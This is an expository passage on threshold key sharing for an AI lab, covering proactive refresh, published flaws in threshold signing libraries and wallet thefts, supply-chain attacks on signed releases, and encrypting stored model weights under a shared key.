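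This only works if nobody has already copied the data on the offline machine. Holder 5 can't change its decryption key while it is off, so an intruder who copied that key and the share 50 before it went offline could read every update and keep the stolen share current. The lab has to count such a holder as compromised in every period until it comes back online and replaces its communication keys.

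Before the online holders erase their old shares, they also need to be sure that the offline holders will end up with matching new ones. Kondi, Magri and colleagues (2021) studied this problem for cryptocurrency wallets in *Refresh When You Wake Up*. They found that in a 2-of-n scheme, any two holders can refresh while they sign, without an extra round of messages, and the rest can catch up later. They proved that for a higher threshold t, this is impossible with fewer than 2(t − 1) holders online. A 3-of-5 group needs at least four online, so the lab can leave at most one holder in the safe during a refresh.

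## Flaws found in threshold signing and refresh software

Intruders attack the software that holders run, which may differ from the protocol that was proved secure. Most of the evidence on how far the two differ comes from cryptocurrency wallets, where threshold keys guard large sums. In *Practical Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading MPC Wallets*, Makriyannis, Yomtov and Galansky (2024) trace flaws most often to code that departs from the protocol, sometimes to weak mathematical assumptions and more rarely to mistakes in the proof. In most of the cases below, one corrupt holder could carry out the attack, whatever the threshold.

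### Omitted checks

In distributed key generation, each holder should choose a polynomial of degree t − 1 and publish t commitments. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) lists ten codebases that did not check the number of commitments, including the reference implementation of FROST, the Zcash Foundation's version and several ECDSA libraries. One corrupt holder could choose a polynomial of higher degree, and the polynomial's values would still pass Feldman's test because recipients would include the extra commitments in the product. In a 3-of-5 group, adding a term in x⁵ raises the threshold to six, so the five holders can never sign.

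This attack needs no signatures and doesn't reveal the key. A group that notices the problem immediately can generate another key, but the same attack during a refresh or resharing could destroy a key already in use. Suppose holder 4 had added x³ to its polynomial in the example refresh. Holders 1, 2 and 3 would then recover 48 instead of 42, and holders 3, 4 and 5 would recover 1. Trail of Bits found no resharing software with this flaw. Software can prevent the attack by counting the commitments and stopping if the number is wrong.

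Binance's open-source library tss-lib, which many wallets have copied, had an equally small flaw. Share number 0 is the key itself, so tss-lib rejected that number, but it checked each number before reducing it modulo the prime. In the running example, a holder that chose number 101 would have received the key, f(101) = f(0) = 42. The fixed version reduces the numbers first, according to mpcsec, a public catalogue of mistakes in such software.

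Threshold ECDSA needs many more checks than FROST. To sign, pairs of share holders multiply their secrets, often with Paillier encryption, which lets one holder compute on a number that another has encrypted. Each holder's Paillier public key must be the product of two large primes. A corrupt holder can publish a key that looks normal but has small factors, and the other holders' replies then leak information about their shares. To prevent this, each holder must supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its key has the right form without revealing the primes.

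The following flaws all allowed one corrupt holder to extract the whole private key:

| Flaw | Software affected | Cause | Signatures needed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters (2020) | tss-lib | No proof that a holder's parameters were sound | 1 | Require the proof |
| BitForge (2023), several holders | tss-lib, Safeheron and others | No proof that Paillier keys were sound | 16, or about a million per other holder with older settings | Require the proof |
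| BitForge (2023), two holders | ZenGo and others | Signing continued after a failure | 256 | Add a proof to each partial signature |
| BitGo (2023) | BitGo's wallet | All zero-knowledge proofs left out | 1 | Make a proof mandatory |
| TSSHOCK (2023) | tss-lib and its copies | Forgeable proofs | 1 or 2 | Encode values unambiguously and repeat the proof enough times |
| CGGMP21 (2025) | Dfns's open-source library | A check missing from the published protocol | Not stated | Add the check |
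| THORChain (2026) | Its copy of tss-lib | Three weaknesses combined | 864 failed attempts | Patch, then change protocol |

*Multiple Bugs in Multi-Party Computation* (Shlomovits and Aumasson, 2020) presented early attacks on these wallets. The designers had two safe options for the parameters that went unchecked. A trusted party could generate them, or each holder could generate its own and prove them sound. According to *Attacking Threshold Wallets* (Aumasson and Shlomovits, 2021), the library mixed the two, so holders generated their own parameters and nobody checked them. The signature that leaked the key still passed verification.

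Three years later, more than 15 wallet providers had BitForge flaws, according to Fireblocks, which discovered the flaws and sells a competing protocol. Makriyannis and colleagues at Fireblocks tested two of the attacks in the table on their own accounts at ZenGo and BitGo and recovered the providers' shares. They also found that an earlier repair had made a practical attack easier. In 2021 the designers of GG18 and GG20, the protocols behind most of these libraries, had changed a setting to close a largely theoretical leak. With the new setting, the practical attack needed only 16 signatures per other holder instead of about a million. Most libraries had not adopted the change.

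Adding holders doesn't help against flaws like these. Threshold Network's *BitForge and TSShock* explains how they relate to tBTC, a Bitcoin service that uses tss-lib and needs 51 of 100 operators to sign. If one corrupt operator can extract the key, an intruder needs to compromise only one of the 100 operators' machines instead of 51.

### Ambiguous encodings and weakened proofs

Software that required zero-knowledge proofs could still accept false ones. In the kind of proof these libraries use, the prover must answer a challenge it can't predict, which the software computes by hashing the values in the proof. tss-lib joined the values with dollar signs without recording their lengths, so two different lists could produce the same string. For example, "a$" followed by "b" and "a" followed by "$b" both became "a$$b". A dishonest prover could exploit this to use one challenge for different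 values. The fix records each value's length.

Multichain, a service for moving assets between blockchains, introduced a different flaw in its copy of the library by cutting this proof from tss-lib's 128 rounds to one. A cheater has a 50% chance of passing a single round, so it could retry until it passed. The security firm Verichains grouped these flaws under the name TSSHOCK and showed that an attacker could exploit them without the other holders noticing.

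### Steps missing from the specification

Software can follow a published protocol exactly and still be insecure. The CGGMP21 signing library from Dfns, a wallet company, omitted a check on Paillier keys because the instructions in the CGGMP21 paper omitted it. Varlakov (2025), in *CGGMP21 Vulnerabilities Patched and Explained*, says the security proof had assumed that holders performed the check. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-66016* (2025).

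Varlakov also describes a weakness that no added check can fix. To save time, ECDSA signers can compute part of a signature before they know the message, but the proof for this faster mode relies on a weaker guarantee than the proof for the full protocol. If the signers use this mode to sign a bare hash that someone else supplies, an attacker can turn the result into a valid signature on a message they never approved. Dfns's newer library therefore blocks the use of this mode with supplied hashes. A lab that signs releases with ECDSA could run the full protocol every time, or have each holder compute the hash from the file.

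Missing documentation can also weaken a refresh. According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2025-58359 Detail* (2025), versions 2.0.0 to 2.1.0 of the Zcash Foundation's FROST software didn't make clear that a refresh cannot lower the threshold. If users asked for a lower threshold, the old one still applied and the shares became less secure. Version 2.2.0 fixed this.

The arithmetic of refreshing suggests why. For a threshold of two, the refresh polynomial has only one random coefficient. Suppose the polynomial is 30x, and the 3-of-5 group adds it to the original shares. Holder 2's share changes by 60, so an intruder who controls holder 2 can divide by 2 and work out everyone else's change. If he stole holder 1's old share, 64, he can add 30 to update it to 94. Later he steals holder 3's new share, 26, and combines the two with holder 2's new share, 55, to recover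 the secret: 3·94 − 3·55 + 26 = 143, which is 42 modulo 101. He never controlled more than two holders in either period, and a proper refresh would have protected the secret from such an attack.

### Failed signatures

Some attacks work by making signing fail. The two-holder protocol in BitForge requires a holder to permanently stop using the key after an invalid signature, because each failure may reveal one bit of the holder's share. Makriyannis and colleagues found that every implementation they examined was vulnerable. Obeying the rule would let an attacker permanently lock a wallet by altering one bit of one message, so they didn't recommend obeying the rule alone.

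THORChain, a cryptocurrency exchange whose independent operators sign jointly, lost about $10 million this way in May 2026. The attacker joined as an ordinary operator and published a Paillier key with small factors. According to THORChain's post-mortem, the attacker then made signing fail 864 times in two and a half days, learning a little about the other operators' shares each time. The known attack on such keys worked in only about one session in 131,000, but two further weaknesses in the software made the leak reliable. The first let the attacker choose what to encrypt, and the second left other signers' secrets poorly masked.

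Binance had fixed all three weaknesses in tss-lib by 2024. THORChain's security team had judged each one harmless on its own and kept its older copy of the library, and its audits missed the danger of combining them. QuillAudits, an auditing firm, blames a library "three years behind on security releases". Nobody had published the combined attack, but the updates would have stopped it, so a lab should install security fixes in this software even when it knows of no attack. The lab should also count failures for each holder. THORChain didn't, and one operator caused more than 14 an hour. If a lab had five known machines signing a few releases a day, somebody would probably have noticed that many failures.

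A refresh during those two and a half days would probably have made the earlier fragments useless. But refreshing can't stop an attack that needs only one signature, because the intruder gets the other holders' current shares all at once. A lab that finds such a flaw must therefore install the patch and also rotate the key.

### Refreshes that stop halfway

Aumasson and Shlomovits found another flaw, which let a resharing destroy the key even though every holder's individual tests worked. A holder that received valid values replaced its old share immediately, while one that received a bad value stopped and kept its old share. One corrupt holder could send good values to some holders and bad values to others, leaving them with a mix of new and old shares. The attack needed no signatures, and sometimes an attacker who could only alter network messages could carry it out.

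In the 3-of-5 example, suppose holders 1 and 2 switch to their new shares, 1 and 87, while holders 3 and 4 keep their old ones, 37 and 89. Neither pair reaches the threshold, and the four shares together are consistent with every possible key. Holder 5 is corrupt and has kept both its old and new shares, so it can complete either set and demand a ransom for doing so. If it disappears, the key is lost.

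The library's developers added a final round in which holders save their new shares only after receiving a confirmation from everyone. Kudelski Security's *Audit of ING's Threshold ECDSA Library* (2021) showed that this fails without a reliable broadcast channel. ING, a Dutch bank, had implemented the repair correctly, but the protocol assumed that everyone would receive the same message. On many networks, a "broadcast" is a series of separate messages, so the corrupt holder can confirm to holders 1 and 2 but report a problem to holders 3 and 4. Only holders 1 and 2 then save their new shares, which splits the group again.

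To switch safely, each holder first tests its new share and saves it beside the old one. It then signs a confirmation that names the period and the commitments to the new polynomial. Holders forward every confirmation they receive, so if holder 5 sends its confirmation only to holders 1 and 2, they pass it on. Each holder erases its old share only after it has a complete set of signed confirmations. A holder that receives the set late still has its new share. Sharma and Srivastava use a similar order: the servers agree on the new commitments and a certificate, activate the new shares, and then erase the old ones.

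A holder that has confirmed must not abandon the refresh alone. If holder 3 gave up waiting for holder 5 and deleted its new share, holder 5 could still send its confirmation to holders 1 and 2. They would then have a complete set, including holder 3's confirmation, and would erase their old shares. Before cancelling a refresh, the staff must therefore halt every holder and check that none has switched. In *Proactive Threshold Wallets With Offline Devices*, Kondi, Magri and colleagues call the property holders need here unanimous erasure.

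The group needs 2t − 1 confirmations to be sure that t honest holders have saved their new shares, because up to t − 1 may come from corrupt holders. In a 3-of-5 group, all five holders must confirm, so one unresponsive machine can delay the switch to the new shares. A 3-of-7 group also needs five confirmations, so it can proceed with two machines missing.

While holders wait, a thief who already has two old shares needs only one more from any waiting machine. Erasing the old shares early would stop him but may leave the honest holders unable to use the key. For a replaceable signing key, a lab can erase the old shares after a set deadline. For a wrapping key, holders should keep both old and new shares until the staff find out what went wrong.

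### Whether one HSM is safer

These flaws are a reason to keep the key in one HSM. *TSSHOCK Breaking MPC Wallets* (2023) observes that threshold ECDSA combines many cryptographic tools, each of which gives attackers another target. Ledger's *Alpha-Rays* (2021), written after another attack on GG18 and GG20, questions protecting large sums with "very new cryptography which didn't pass the test of time". Ledger has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells hardware wallets, but the later history of these protocols supports its concern.

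For a rough estimate, suppose an intruder has a 1% chance of breaking into any given machine, including an HSM, during a period, independently of the others. A single HSM then has a 1% chance of losing the key. A sound 3-of-5 scheme has about a 0.001% chance, but this rises to 4.9% if one corrupt holder can extract the key. The threshold scheme is therefore safer unless the chance that it has such a flaw and the intruder knows about it exceeds about 20%. For Paillier-based ECDSA, a risk that high is believable. Single devices can have hidden flaws too, as *How a hidden flaw in Coldcard wallets led to an $88.6m Bitcoin theft* (Bebnev, 2026) describes.

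The risk depends heavily on the signature type. The attack did not affect THORChain's vaults for Solana and other currencies that use EdDSA, the family that includes Ed25519. The two FROST flaws above could make a key unusable or weaken a refresh, but neither let one corrupt holder extract a sound key. A lab that can choose should therefore prefer Schnorr-type signatures to ECDSA. ECDSA protocols without Paillier can also have flaws. According to mpcsec, one implementation from the DKLS family, to which THORChain may move, leaked a few secret bits whenever a consistency check passed or failed.

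Audits do find these mistakes. *Audit-Report Coinbase cb-mpc Library Crypto 12.2024* (Heiderich, Kobeissi and Bleichenbacher, 2024) reports that Coinbase's refresh code lacked a check that its security proof required, and rates another weakness in the same refresh as high severity. But auditors mostly look for known kinds of mistake in a limited body of code, and THORChain gives this as the reason its own audits missed the attack.

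Formal verification uses software to check a proof or whether code matches its specification. It could expose a gap like the one in CGGMP21, where the proof relied on a step that the instructions left out. It would not have caught the resharing problem at ING if the modelers had also assumed a reliable broadcast channel.

Published standards give auditors a fixed text to compare code against. *Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading Wallets* (2023) proposed repairs for BitForge at a NIST workshop, and these were meant to fit the standardization effort. RFC 9591 covers signing with FROST but not distributed key generation or refreshing, where one holder could raise the threshold or a user could weaken the shares. A lab that adopts FROST should have those parts audited separately and test them with wrong polynomial degrees, conflicting confirmations and refreshes cut off at every step.

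## Signing model releases and attestations

Even flawless threshold signing software will sign malware if three of the five key-share holders approve it. A joint signature is only as useful as the checks the holders make before approving, and what they can check depends on what they sign.

### What the signature covers

A model release usually includes weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine new weights with the tokenizer from an older release, and every signature would still be valid. Publishers therefore sign a manifest, which lists all the files and their hashes.

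*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for such manifests. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, formalised it in June 2025 and calls it a standard, though publishers adopt it voluntarily. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model files don't change. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that file's structure. The hashes form an in-toto statement, a common format for claims about how software was made. An envelope format called DSSE holds the statement and its signature. The outer layer is a bundle in the format of Sigstore, a free public service for signing software, and it adds what a verifier needs to check the signature. DSSE includes the length of each field in the signed bytes, which avoids the ambiguity that made tss-lib's proofs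 forgeable.

OMS works with bare keys, certificates from a company's own authority, and Sigstore's short-lived certificates. The project's software, *model-signing*, can also use devices that support PKCS #11, the usual programming interface for HSMs. A threshold group could provide the same interface, so the software would treat it as one HSM.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's model hub, in which the hub signs models automatically during upload. This saves authors work, but anyone who took over an author's account could probably get a model signed the same way.

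*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends OMS. CoSAI is an industry project under the standards body OASIS, and its governing board approved the document in September 2025 as guidance outside the standards track. The document divides signed claims about models into three kinds: integrity claims that a model has certain hashes, provenance claims that a certain process made it from certain inputs, and property claims, such as its score on a test.

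A holder can check an integrity claim by hashing the files. Fully checking a provenance claim would mean repeating the training run, which is far too expensive. A holder could check a test score by repeating the test, but more often it would only confirm that the evaluation team had signed a report on these exact files. A joint signature on an evaluation attestation therefore shows that three holders confirmed the report was genuine, but the score may still be wrong.

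In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) proposes a longer chain of statements. It starts with the training data, continues through the weights and the deployed model, and ends with a signature on every output. Each statement contains the hash of the one before. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and this version expired on 2 October 2026 without becoming a standard.

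The lab hashes every training document, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left. With 15 million documents, the number in the draft's example, it can prove that one document was in the collection by revealing about 24 hashes. It can't prove that it trained the model on that collection and nothing else, so users have to trust the lab on that.

The draft uses a root key that lasts for years, model-signing keys that last for months, and output-signing keys that last for days or weeks. Sharif acknowledges that anyone who compromises the root key can forge the whole chain, and protects it with an HSM and ceremonies with several participants. A lab would rarely sign with the root and model-signing keys, so it could split them among distant holders. Splitting an output-signing key this way would work poorly because two rounds of messages between distant sites would add about 0.3 seconds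 to every answer.

### One release in a 3-of-5 scheme

Suppose a lab is releasing a 640 GB model as 128 weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer. At the end of training, the training team hashed the weights and signed the hashes. CoSAI recommends signing this early because an insider could tamper with the weights between training and publication. The evaluation team then tested files with the same hashes and signed a report that includes the hashes.

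On release day, the build pipeline collects the 130 files, writes the manifest and sends it to the coordinator, which forwards it to five holders run by different teams. Before using its share, each holder makes four checks:

1. It fetches the files through its own account and recomputes every hash. At 2 GB a second, this takes a little over five minutes.
2. It compares the hashes with those that the training and evaluation teams signed. It gets these statements directly from the two teams.
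3. It confirms that two people on the lab's list of approvers have signed the manifest's hash with keys on hardware tokens.
4. It confirms that the version number is new and that the folder contains no files missing from the manifest.

If an intruder replaces a weight file before the pipeline hashes it, the manifest will match the files and the first check will pass. The second check will fail, because the evaluators tested a different file.

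Labs often convert weights to a smaller format (quantization) before release, which changes every hash. The evaluators can test the converted files, or each holder can repeat the conversion and compare the results if the software always produces identical output. Sharif suggests recording how far each layer of the converted model differs from the original and rejecting large errors. This check is weaker because an attacker could keep the changes small. The draft cites an attack on quantized models that succeeded 88.7% of the time while passing all standard security checks.

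Suppose that holder 1 is down for maintenance and holder 2 refuses to sign because its list of approvers is out of date. The other three approve the release, exchange commitments and send their partial signatures to the coordinator, which combines them. These form a valid signature only if all three holders signed exactly the same bytes, so the software first puts the manifest into a canonical form, in which the same files always appear in the same order.

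Holder 2's refusal was a false alarm, but the coordinator could have ignored a justified refusal in the same way. A 3-of-5 group can sign over the objections of two holders. The lab should therefore pause the release after any refusal until a person has found the reason.

The coordinator then submits the signature to a public append-only log, such as Sigstore's Rekor, which returns a proof that it contains the new entry. Each holder compares the log with its own record of the manifests it has approved. A signature that matches no approved release would show that somebody had collected three shares or found another way to get a signature. A thief who has the key can leave forgeries out of the log, so this check works only if users' software rejects signatures without a proof from the log. Logging also makes the time of the release public, and for internal models a lab can run a private log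 instead.

The user's software checks the signature against the lab's public key, checks the log's proof, hashes the downloaded files and compares the hashes with the manifest. CoSAI recommends doing this right after the download and again just before loading the model. A user who needs only some of the files can check those alone.

### Intruders who never steal a key

In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders changed the source code of a network management product while the company's build system was compiling it, and SolarWinds then signed the result with its own key. CoSAI cites the attack as an example in its warning that signing keys can leak, but sharing the key among five holders would not have stopped it if they signed whatever the build system sent them.

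The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows the same weakness in a system that did require several signers. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from a wallet whose signers each held a separate key on a hardware device. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The attackers had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the wallet's software, and altered the web page where Bybit's staff reviewed transactions. The page showed a routine transfer, but the data sent to the hardware devices gave the attackers control of the wallet. The devices displayed this data in a form that was hard to interpret, and the signers approved it.

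Bybit's signers had separate keys but relied on the same web page to check what they were signing. A threshold scheme would have produced an equally valid signature on the fraudulent transaction, even if the shares had been refreshed that morning. Holders need separate sources of information as well as separate shares.

In 2026, a release of LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects applications to many companies' AI models, went wrong in a similar way. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week. LiteLLM acknowledged that on 21 October its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a version that stole users' credentials.

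*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key for another LiteLLM system. The company had accidentally published the key in May and marked it for revocation, but never revoked it. On 10 October the attacker used it to get a GitHub token, a stored login credential, belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organization. The token bypassed GitHub's second login factor. With this access, the attacker also stole tokens from two engineers.

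The attacker failed to get a change to the release repository approved, then used the owner's token to override the repository's protections. The change made the pipeline take its source code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of the genuine BerriAI/litellm. Normally, an engineer starts a release and an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. That week, to publish bug fixes faster, the company had let any two engineers start and approve releases. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

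According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the package went online at 11:39 UTC, and records of the release disappeared about 15 minutes later. PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, quarantined the package at 13:23.

LiteLLM had strengthened its release process only months earlier. According to its *Security Update*, attackers had published malicious versions in March, apparently through a maintainer's PyPI account. Dholakia reports in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that the company then moved releases to a separate repository, stopped using long-lived credentials to publish on PyPI, and began signing its Docker images. These changes made credentials harder to steal, but in October the attacker used the release process itself.

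CoSAI argues that signing makes attacks harder because intruders must compromise both the system that builds a file and the one that signs it. At LiteLLM, the owner's token gave the attacker control of both. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could also have used the token to remove the two-person rule, and that the attacker probably used separate accounts to attract less attention.

A holder that kept the correct repository name in its own configuration would have detected the extra hyphen and refused to sign. But the attacker could instead have put the malicious code in the genuine repository. To catch this, holders would need reviewers' signatures approving that exact version of the code, made with keys that GitHub doesn't control. Build system administrators must also be unable to change the holders' rules on their own, and any change should require at least as many people as signing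 a release.

LiteLLM relaxed its rule to publish more often, and a lab with slow checks will be tempted to do the same. In the example, software can do nearly all of the holders' work, and people are needed only for the two approvals and any refusal.

### What would have changed at OpenAI

Of the three measures, sharing would have helped most in OpenAI's two exposures. When the malicious Axios package ran in the Mac signing job in March, the job would have had only a credential for requesting signatures. OpenAI could have cancelled that credential and compared the holders' records with its releases. It would have had no reason to replace the certificate or set Mac users a deadline, as long as the malware had reached fewer than three holders. In May, the code repositories the attackers reached would have contained no signing keys, though OpenAI would also have had to keep the shares and any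 backups of them out of those repositories.

Refreshing would have helped only if OpenAI had already split the key and the attackers had reached some of the shares. If one of five shares had been in the repositories in May, OpenAI could have refreshed all five the same day without determining whether the attackers had copied that share, and users would have noticed nothing.

Even with the signing key shared, malware in the March job could have submitted its own program for signature. Independent checks would have guarded against this. Each holder could have compiled the app from the approved source code and compared the result with the file it was asked to sign. This works only if builds are reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces identical files. The holders would also have to compare the files before signing, because Apple's signature becomes part of the app.

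However, rebuilding can miss malicious third-party code. If the source code calls for the newest version of Axios, every holder downloads the same malicious package, and all the results match. The holders therefore need fixed versions of third-party code and a waiting period for new ones, both of which OpenAI found missing from its workflow. The holders' checks also can't stop a thief who has the whole key, because he can sign on his own computer.

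### What platforms and certificate authorities accept

OpenAI could not simply have switched its apps to FROST. Apple, Microsoft and Google decide which signatures their systems accept, and their usual choices are RSA and ECDSA:

| Release | Usual signature types | Other constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Mac app outside Apple's store | RSA, 2,048 bits | Apple issues the certificate and must notarize the app |
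| iPhone app | RSA, 2,048 bits | Apple signs the app again before distribution |
| Windows program with a public certificate | RSA of at least 3,072 bits, or ECDSA | Key in certified hardware; certificate lasts at most 460 days |
| Android app on Google Play | RSA or ECDSA | Google usually holds the final signing key |
| Model signed with OMS | Any type that users' software supports | None from a platform |

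For apps in Apple's and Google's stores, a thief with the developer's key also needs access to the developer's store account, because the store adds the signature that phones check. Splitting the key therefore adds less protection for these apps than for Mac and Windows programs that users download directly from the lab.

For those programs, an RSA key is easier to share than an ECDSA key, and using one avoids the Paillier-based protocols behind most of the key-extraction flaws in wallets. To get a certificate, the lab must sign a request with the new private key, which the holders can do together. Signing tools are built to use a local key or a hardware token, so the lab would need an adapter that passes each hash to the holders and returns the signature.

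Hardware rules are a bigger obstacle. Since June 2023, the CA/Browser Forum, a standards group of certificate authorities and software companies, has required code-signing keys to be generated and kept in hardware certified to at least FIPS 140-2 Level 2 or Common Criteria EAL 4+. A dealer who splits an RSA key would have to take it out of that hardware, unless the hardware can split the key itself. The rules were written for a whole key in a single device, so a lab should get its certificate authority's agreement before building a threshold system for Windows releases.

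Labs have more freedom with models because they can choose or supply the verification software. A lab could use Ed25519 keys and FROST if its users' software accepts them. But ECDSA is common here too. Sharif's draft requires it, and LiteLLM introduced an ECDSA public key after the hijack.

### Other ways to guard a signing key

Threshold signing competes with four simpler arrangements. The table assumes that an intruder briefly controls one machine used for signing:

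| Method | What the intruder gets | Must verifiers change? | Can users see who signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold signature | One share, useless after the next refresh | No | No, only the lab's key |
| Multi-signature policy | One of several keys, or its use if it is in an HSM | Yes, to support the policy | Yes, each key separately |
| One HSM with quorum approval | Requests that still need approval, or the whole key if he breaks the HSM | No | No, only the lab's key |
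| Short-lived Sigstore certificates | Signatures while he has access | Yes, to check identities and the log | The workflow or account |
| Plain rotation | The whole key, usable until verifiers stop trusting it | At each rotation | No, only the lab's key |

An intruder in the build pipeline can get a malicious release signed under any of these methods if no signer independently checks what they are signing.

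The Update Framework (TUF), a design for secure software updates, is the best-known example of a multi-signature policy. The publisher distributes a root file that lists the trusted keys and the number of signatures required. To change the keys, the publisher issues a new root file signed with enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones, and users' software follows the change automatically. Sigstore protects its root file this way. Five people have keys on hardware tokens, and three must sign.

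A stolen key in such a scheme works until a new root file removes it, so an intruder could collect three keys over several years. The publisher must therefore replace the keys regularly instead of refreshing shares. However, every holder can use an ordinary HSM and signing software, without the protocols that failed in cryptocurrency wallets. The scheme also works with ML-DSA, and three ML-DSA-65 signatures add only about 10 kB to a model of several hundred gigabytes. If holders sign a malicious release, the public can see which ones did.

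A threshold signature is the same whichever three holders take part, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the security team signed or objected. The holders can keep signed records of each session, but users have to trust the lab to publish them.

With quorum approval, one HSM contains the whole key and signs only after several employees approve with smart cards or tokens. On some devices the quorum covers only administrative tasks, such as making backups, so a lab should confirm that it applies to every signature. This method meets the certificate authorities' rules, and it would have kept OpenAI's keys out of the signing job and the repositories. It does not protect against a flaw in the HSM itself or a corrupt administrator with access to its backups. Approvers can also make the same mistake as Bybit's signers if their only information comes from the build system.

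Sigstore's usual method avoids storing a signing key. A release workflow creates a new key pair, proves its identity through a service such as GitHub, and receives a certificate that is valid for about ten minutes. The workflow then signs the release, records the signature in the public log, and discards the private key. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* says the company has signed its images this way since 15 November 2026. Users check that the certificate names LiteLLM's release workflow on the main branch of its release repository.

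The new method leaves no signing key for an intruder to copy, but it probably would not have stopped the October hijack. The attacker had overridden the release repository's protections and changed the pipeline, so a malicious build could have received a certificate with the correct name. Short-lived certificates protect against key theft, but they depend entirely on the security of the account or workflow that requests them.

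Plain key rotation limits how long a stolen key is useful but makes work for users. LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key two days after the hijack and moved to short-lived certificates about three weeks later. Its users now need one key for images published before the hijack, another for those from late October to mid-November, and an identity check for newer ones. Some also had to change tools because Google's Binary Authorization, which blocks unsigned images on Google's cloud, cannot check the newest signatures.

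LiteLLM tells users to trust the old key only on images published before the hijacked release. A thief with that key could put any date on a forgery, so users need independent evidence of the date, such as the public log. A threshold scheme has the same problem if someone collects enough shares in one period, because the lab must then rotate the key.

For models, a multi-signature policy is usually the better choice, because the lab can supply a verifier that supports it and avoid the risks of threshold software. Each holder can publish a separate OMS signature file, and the verifier can require any three of the five. For Mac and Windows apps, whose verifiers check for one signature from the lab, an HSM with quorum approval is the sensible starting point. Threshold RSA is worth the extra work when a lab is unwilling to trust a single device and the platform or certificate authority allows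 a split key.

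## Keeping stored model weights encrypted under a shared key

Proactive sharing suits stored weights better than it suits model releases. For signing models, several separate keys usually serve a lab better than one shared key, because users' software can stop trusting a stolen key. Nobody can update a stolen copy of encrypted weights. Suppose a lab splits a data key into three strings, encrypts each under a different HSM's key, and stores the results beside the weights. A thief who has copied the files can then collect the three strings over several years. The lab could stop him by splitting the data key again every week, but some machine would have to assemble the key each time. A refresh gives the same protection without assembling the key.

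### Sharing the weights or only their key

A model with one trillion parameters of 8 bits each takes up about 1 TB. A lab could share the weights themselves byte by byte, which would take 5 TB of storage in a 3-of-5 group. In a refresh, every holder sends 1 TB of polynomial values to each of the four others, or 20 TB in total. If each holder has a 10 gigabit per second connection, the transfer takes about 53 minutes.

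Checking the values requires more traffic than sending them. Feldman's commitments work on large numbers, so the holders would pack the weights into about 31 billion 32-byte numbers. Each holder would publish two commitments per number, or 2 TB, and sending these to all the other holders would add 40 TB of traffic. Methods that check many values at once would reduce this traffic, but the lab would still have to refresh every model it keeps and every checkpoint saved during training.

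*Secret Sharing Made Short* (Krawczyk, 1993) avoids most of this extra storage by encrypting the file first. The holders share only the key with Shamir's method, and they divide the encrypted file into five fragments, any three of which can rebuild it. For example, three encrypted numbers, 20, 7 and 55, can be the coefficients of f(x) = 20 + 7x + 55x². The five holders get f(1) to f(5) modulo 101, which are 82, 52, 31, 19 and 16. Any three of these values determine the parabola and so all three numbers. Because all three coefficients are data, rather than one secret and two random numbers as in Shamir's scheme, each fragment is a third as long as the file, and five fragments take up about 1.7 TB. A fragment reveals something about the encrypted file, but this is harmless while the key is safe.

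The lab can also leave the encrypted file in ordinary storage and secret-share only the 32-byte key that decrypts it. In a refresh, each of the five holders sends a 32-byte value to each of the other four, for a total of 640 bytes. Commitments, encryption and signatures bring the total to a few kilobytes.

| What the holders keep | Storage | New shares sent per refresh | What a thief must collect |
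|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the weights | 5 TB | 20 TB | Three 1 TB shares from one period |
| Encrypted fragments and key shares | 1.7 TB | 640 bytes | Three fragments from any time and three key shares from one period |
| Key shares only | 1 TB per copy, stored elsewhere | 640 bytes | One copy from any time and three key shares from one period |

A refresh can make stolen parts of the model useless only if the weights themselves are split into shares. A thief would then have to get 3 TB out of three machines before the next refresh. Splitting the weights could be worthwhile for a model that a lab wants to keep for years but never run. It adds little for a model in daily use, because every server that runs the model needs the complete weights.

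Fragments mainly serve as a backup that takes less storage than full copies. To survive the loss of any two sites, a lab needs either three full copies, which take 3 TB, or five fragments. Large storage systems already spread files over several sites in much this way, so a lab can use one to store the encrypted file and share the key among five separate holders. Some of these systems store the first three fragments as unmodified thirds of the encrypted file, so a thief with the key and two of those fragments could read two-thirds of the model.

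### Unwrapping the data key together

The holders can use a wrapping key jointly if it is a public-private key pair rather than a single symmetric key. Anyone with the public key can then wrap a data key, but three holders must work together to unwrap it.

The machine that encrypts the model protects the data key with a form of ElGamal encryption. It draws a random number r and saves C = gʳ beside the files. It then raises the public half of the wrapping key, Y = gˢ, to the power r, hashes the result into a one-time key, and encrypts the data key with that. Then it erases r, the one-time key and the data key. Since Yʳ and Cˢ both equal gʳˢ, anyone who can raise C to the power s can recover the one-time key.

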